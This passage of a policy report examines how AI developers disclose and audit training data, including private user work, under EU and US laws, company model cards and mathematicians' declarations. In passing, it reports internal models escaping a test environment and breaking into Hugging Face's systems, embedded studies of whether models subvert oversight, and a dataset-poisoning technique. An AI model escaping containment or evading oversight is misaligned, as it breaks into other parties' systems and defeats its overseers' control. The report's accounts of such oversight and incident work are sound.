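OpenAI's program comes closest on access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs, according to the announcement (quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An auditor investigating a data complaint would need much the same material, but the first assessments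 cover "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert oversight. The team will receive relevant training data, but will use it to find out whether training encouraged that behavior. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

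The terms for Transluce would be a particular problem in a dispute over an internal-only model. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get access to at least one such model during the six-week pilot but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, though the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under similar terms, an auditor who found the mathematician's drafts in a research model's training data could tell the board but not the public.

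Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's program falls well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Access to staff would also matter in a data complaint, because an engineer may remember an experiment that nobody logged.

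One of Apollo Research's terms would be useful in a data audit. Its staff can't publish what they learn from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo's staff may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. With a similar rule, the mathematician would at least learn which part of a denial the company refused to formally confirm.

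An earlier investigation at OpenAI is a closer precedent, because it reconstructed a past event. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on-site examining how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Data auditors with the same limits would struggle to trace a checkpoint or search a training set.

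The White House accord is broader but much less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are also due to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Their list of deadlines includes nothing about users' or collaborators' data and no date for finishing an audit.

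Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work. The question still applies to a data complaint, because a mathematician would have little reason to trust an auditor that the company alone had chosen.

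Illinois will have the firmest requirement under SB 315, which obliges large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the clause, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, limits the audit to compliance with the section that contains it. That section requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company could break a contract by training a theorem-proving model on someone's drafts without affecting that framework.

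Embedded assessments would be the easiest of the three to extend. Charnock and colleagues already list training-data integrity and regulatory compliance among possible later subjects, though they are mainly concerned with safety. OpenAI could ask an assessor who already has access to checkpoints and training data to also investigate a sample of data complaints. OpenAI would also have to provide retention logs, account histories and retrieval logs, and let the assessor publish findings about models that the company never releases.

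## What must developers disclose about training data, and what do they disclose?

An auditor could inspect a company's records, but everyone else depends on what the company publishes. In the EU and California, companies must publish a summary of the training data behind the models they offer to the public. These requirements don't normally cover internal-only models. Disclosure law therefore has a gap that OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises about "our models" avoid. The company in the invented case could publish its theorem without telling the public anything about how it trained the research model.

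| Law | When the duty starts | What the company must disclose about training data | Does it reach internal-only models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When the company places a general-purpose model on the EU market | A public summary, including a part on user data | Usually not |
| California AB 2013 | Before the company makes a generative AI system available to the public | A high-level summary of the datasets | No |
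| California SB 53 | Partly on release, partly on internal use | Nothing specific | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Nothing specific | Yes, for safety risks |
| GDPR right of access (EU) | When a person asks | How the company uses that person's data | Yes, while the data is identifiable |

### The EU's training summary

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must follow a template that the European Commission drew up after a consultation with more than 430 responses, according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

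The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training. The company answers yes or no to two questions about user data: whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products and services. If it used data from other products, it describes them in general terms. It does not have to say how many conversations it used, which months they came from or how it used them. It can also leave out data the model only looks up while working, such as stored chats it searches.

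Companies must also disclose their use of synthetic data and identify models that generated it. If the company in the invented case trained its next chatbot on proofs written by the research model, the public might learn of the research model's contribution only from this disclosure. The mathematician still could not tell from the summary whether the research model had itself been trained on the drafts.

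The research model would probably never need a summary, because the company does not place it on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. Both conditions are open to dispute, because a teacher model that writes much of a chatbot's training data may well be essential to a product, and training on identifiable chats may affect users' data protection rights. But a recital only helps courts interpret the Act, and the Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company that built a model only to prove theorems could rely on that exemption.

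OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, so it would find it harder to rely on the research exemption for that model. The training-data summary would be due when the model reached the EU market, weeks or months after its mathematical results became public.

The first major amendment to the AI Act came into force in the summer of 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026). It is separate from the proposed GDPR changes that are still under negotiation. The amendment delayed some deadlines, but core transparency duties under Article 50 still applied from August 2 (Stephenson Harwood, *Neural Network*, 2026). Those duties concern telling people when they are dealing with AI or its output, so they do not help anyone find out about training data.

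### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, is more detailed than the EU template in some ways. A developer must post documentation on its website before a generative AI system is "made publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not it charges for the system, and again before it releases a substantial modification. The wording closely resembles the release-only pledge in the invented case, and it likewise doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company.

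For systems that it does release, the developer must summarize the sources or owners of its datasets, when it collected the data and when it first used the datasets in development. These dates are close to what Thom wanted to know about Astra, but the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer might give a period of several years and add that collection is continuing. The developer must also state whether the datasets contain personal information and whether it used synthetic data. It might correctly answer that a dataset of thoroughly de-identified proofs contains no personal information, even if every proof came from a private chat.

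AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave developers unsure how much detail to provide. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

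xAI's trade secret argument is strongest for a detailed list of datasets, because a rival could learn from it which sources are worth buying. It is weaker for a statement that a model did or did not train on users' chats. Most large developers already admit to training on some chats, and a rival cannot buy another company's chats anyway.

### Laws that do cover internal models

Lawmakers have regulated internal-only models out of concern for safety. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for risks from internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out. Under SB 53, the largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. But SB 53 requires a public report on each new model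 only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to someone outside the company.

These laws, like the Illinois audit requirement, concern safety risks and not the use of private drafts, so the mathematician cannot learn from any of this where a model's ideas came from. The laws do weaken one possible objection to disclosure, because companies that must already track their internal frontier models for safety reasons cannot easily argue that listing those models would be too much work.

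People in the EU can also use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask a company whether it holds their personal data, why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it will keep it, and to request a copy. The company normally has a month to reply, and it must do so whether or not it has released a model. Thom, who works in Dresden, could use this right to ask about the chats on his account.

An access request could produce useful facts about settings and storage, but the company might describe its purpose only as "improving our models". The company also does not have to re-identify chats it can no longer connect to a person. The GDPR lets companies protect trade secrets when they answer, but they can't use trade secrets as a reason to refuse all information. An access request made before de-identification is probably the best legal tool for an individual who wants to know about an internal-only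 model.

### What companies publish about user data

Companies also describe their training data in system cards or model cards, which they publish alongside new models. These cards usually contain one or two sentences on user data. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed three sources, including its users, which are the same three it gives in its general explanation of how it develops models.

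Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 listed training data from users who had opted in, and from contractors, other companies and Anthropic's own models. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it trained on data from users of its products and services and on their interactions with the model, subject to its terms and users' settings. Meta disclosed in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4, whose weights outsiders can download, on public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI.

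These statements confirm that the companies train models on user data, but they would be the same whether or not a particular person's drafts were included. None of the four companies said how much user data it used, or whether it used the chats as text to predict, as ratings or as tasks. Anthropic gave a cutoff date of March 2025 for web data but gave none for users' conversations. The date for conversations matters more to Thom and Buckmaster because their unpublished work was never on the web.

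Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), the AI Act's open-source exemptions require public weights and public information about the model's architecture and use. Developers who qualify must still publish the training summary. If a second company fine-tunes the model and becomes its provider, that company's commitments under the transparency chapter of the EU's code cover only the fine-tuning, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A mathematician may then have to read both companies' documents to learn about the model.

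The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes far more. It releases the training data for its OLMo models, along with code and intermediate checkpoints. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. An author who suspected that an OLMo model was trained on their paper could search the data for it, without membership inference or a lawsuit. A paraphrase would still be hard to find, but an outside specialist could search the data for one.

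A company that trains on private conversations cannot copy this approach without publishing the conversations. Ai2's post-training data has included chats from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. That arrangement would not work for a mathematician who wants to keep a proof private until it is finished. For unpublished work, the realistic aim is to disclose facts about the data while keeping the data secret.

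The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers led by a team at Stanford, measures what companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers checked 13 companies' flagship models against 100 indicators. A company satisfies an indicator by disclosing enough about one topic. The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

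The average fell partly because the team added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI to the index and introduced new indicators, some about how companies acquire data. The low scores for data are more informative than the change in the average. But companies earn points for disclosing information, and the team cannot verify that it is true. Because the index covers flagship products, a company could also score well while publishing nothing about its research models.

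### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have issued three major statements on AI since June 2026. Only the first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), contains a direct demand about training data. It came out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

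The declaration states that "material should not be used as training data without consent". It makes no exception for internal models, so a company that trained only a research model on someone's paper without consent would still violate it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI who helped write the declaration, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that people's work was being used for AI development without their consent, even though they never meant to contribute to it.

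The demand appears in the declaration's recommendations to mathematical organizations, which include writing sample licensing agreements. The declaration also calls on publishers to let authors opt out of AI training. These measures mainly help people with published papers. Someone who pastes a draft into a chatbot has accepted the company's terms, and no publisher is involved.

Two other recommendations would do more for collaborators. The declaration recommends that organizations provide legal help to mathematicians negotiating with AI companies, and that partnerships with these companies must leave contributors free to speak openly about company policies. If FrontierMath contributors had been free to do so and the intermediary had received better legal advice, the contributors might have learned about OpenAI's access before writing any problems.

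Ochigame also said, in a press interview quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that when OpenAI announced a proof in the spring, it revealed nothing about its training data, methods, the prompts people had written or the computing power it had used. UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* raised a related concern, that AI companies are not open about which data they train on or how they will use it.

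Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honors, published a second statement. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories argue that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians solve them to gain understanding. They warn of "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" when companies rush to announce results, but do not ask for training records or limits on training. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026).

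AGMAI, the advisory group that asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, formed after OpenAI responded to that statement. Its nine unpaid members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of them about forming an external board, and they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead. The group can only advise. Hairer wrote that AI companies "can choose to simply ignore it" and would probably try to use its statements for publicity, but he thought that refusing to help would make it harder to complain about bad practice.

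AGMAI based its September recommendations partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. For each result, it wants the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. These technical details do not include training data. AGMAI also wants the company to document how it came to use AI on that problem, which for Navier–Stokes would have meant explaining the rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort.

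AGMAI recommends that companies search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. The author of a published lemma would then get credit without having to show that the model had trained on it. This can't help the mathematician in the invented case, whose drafts do not appear in any literature search. Credit for private work still depends on knowing what the company did with the data.

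### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI consulted AGMAI before publishing its large set of results on October 6 and followed some of its advice.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from an unreleased model and said it was important to keep evaluating such models |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Did not list prompts among the details it announced |
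| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time and estimated cost | Estimated computing use by comparison with ChatGPT Pro |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
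| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published computer-checkable versions of many proofs and promised more |

The release made the proofs much easier to check. Constantin reports that OpenAI also promised to keep every earlier version public, so mathematicians can see what it corrects. OpenAI's announcement did not mention training data. Readers could learn roughly how much computing a proof had taken, but not whether the model had trained on anyone's work on the same problem.

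The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole release, saying that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). If many did so, OpenAI would lose some of its supply of expert data, and that possibility gives mathematicians more influence than an advisory group has alone. But a boycott would not withdraw anything they had already submitted.

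On October 26, OpenAI announced three further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had recruited outside experts to organize groups to study them. These groups respond to AGMAI's concern that people should come to understand AI-generated proofs, but not to Thom's concern about where the ideas originated.

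OpenAI did address training three weeks later, when it expanded a program that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. Up to 200,000 researchers will be able to take part, and each new grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. OpenAI says in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that, by default, it will not train "our models" on data shared through the program. That wording includes internal models, and the policy reverses the usual default for personal accounts. This is an improvement for a mathematician who starts a new project, but it is a promise about the future and does not disclose what OpenAI did with the chats researchers had already written.

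### Why companies withhold details

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out how the company had built the dataset, among other details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive reason has become stronger as companies spend more on data. A rival that knew which sources, filters and proportions had worked could save months of experiments. Even research divisions with academic habits hold back information. Jim Portegies, who led work on the Leiden declaration, noted that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind its 2024 mathematics system AlphaProof in a journal.

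But most of what the mathematician needs would be of little use to a rival. OpenAI has disclosed when it started training its internal model, and it told the New York Times that two months of one person's prompts had no influence. A general cutoff date for user data would reveal no more about its methods than those statements did. Companies can reasonably keep their dataset proportions secret, but that does not justify secrecy about whether they used customers' work.

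The security argument also has some merit. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows when a Wikipedia page will be copied into a dataset can insert false text just beforehand. A company that announced its next collection date for user chats might invite similar attacks. It can avoid this by publishing the date after collection ends, which is soon enough for someone who wants to know whether an old conversation was used.

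Privacy is a good reason not to publish chats, and sometimes a reason not to describe a small group of them too precisely. If a company disclosed that it had trained on work about non-sofic groups from three accounts in Dresden, colleagues could guess whose they were. Companies could avoid most of this problem by publishing only broad categories and answering people privately about their own chats.

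The risk of litigation may explain much of companies' caution about disclosure, though they seldom emphasize it. When the EU published its template for training data summaries, Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) predicted that rights holders would examine the summaries to decide whether to sue. A company that volunteers more information than its competitors therefore takes on more legal risk. This risk is a better argument for a common rule than for continued secrecy, because a rule would expose all companies to similar demands. The rule would have to include some checking, because a company that has used data improperly would still lose by disclosing it.

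### What a useful disclosure would contain

An internal-only model has no release date, so a disclosure rule needs another trigger. A natural choice is the publication of a significant result the model produced. The company would then disclose the facts when other researchers first have a reason to ask for them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that their framework for internal deployments could inform both public documents and private reports to regulators. A data disclosure could be divided the same way, with general facts in public and answers about individual accounts in private. For the model that proved the mathematician's conjecture, the public part would need to include:

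1. **The model and its history.** An identifier for the checkpoint that produced the result, the earlier models it started from, and the dates of each training run.
2. **The cutoff for user data.** The latest date of any user conversation that contributed to the model or its predecessors, including conversations the company de-identified.
3. **The kinds of private data.** Which products the data came from, and whether it included feedback, chats flagged for safety review, customers' shared data or collaborators' work.
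4. **How the company used it.** Whether the data served as training text, ratings, reinforcement learning tasks or tests for choosing checkpoints, and whether the model could look up stored conversations.
5. **Derived data.** Whether summaries, synthetic examples, reward models or internal teachers carried the data into the model indirectly.
6. **Missing records.** Which of these facts the company could not establish, and where someone can ask about their own account.
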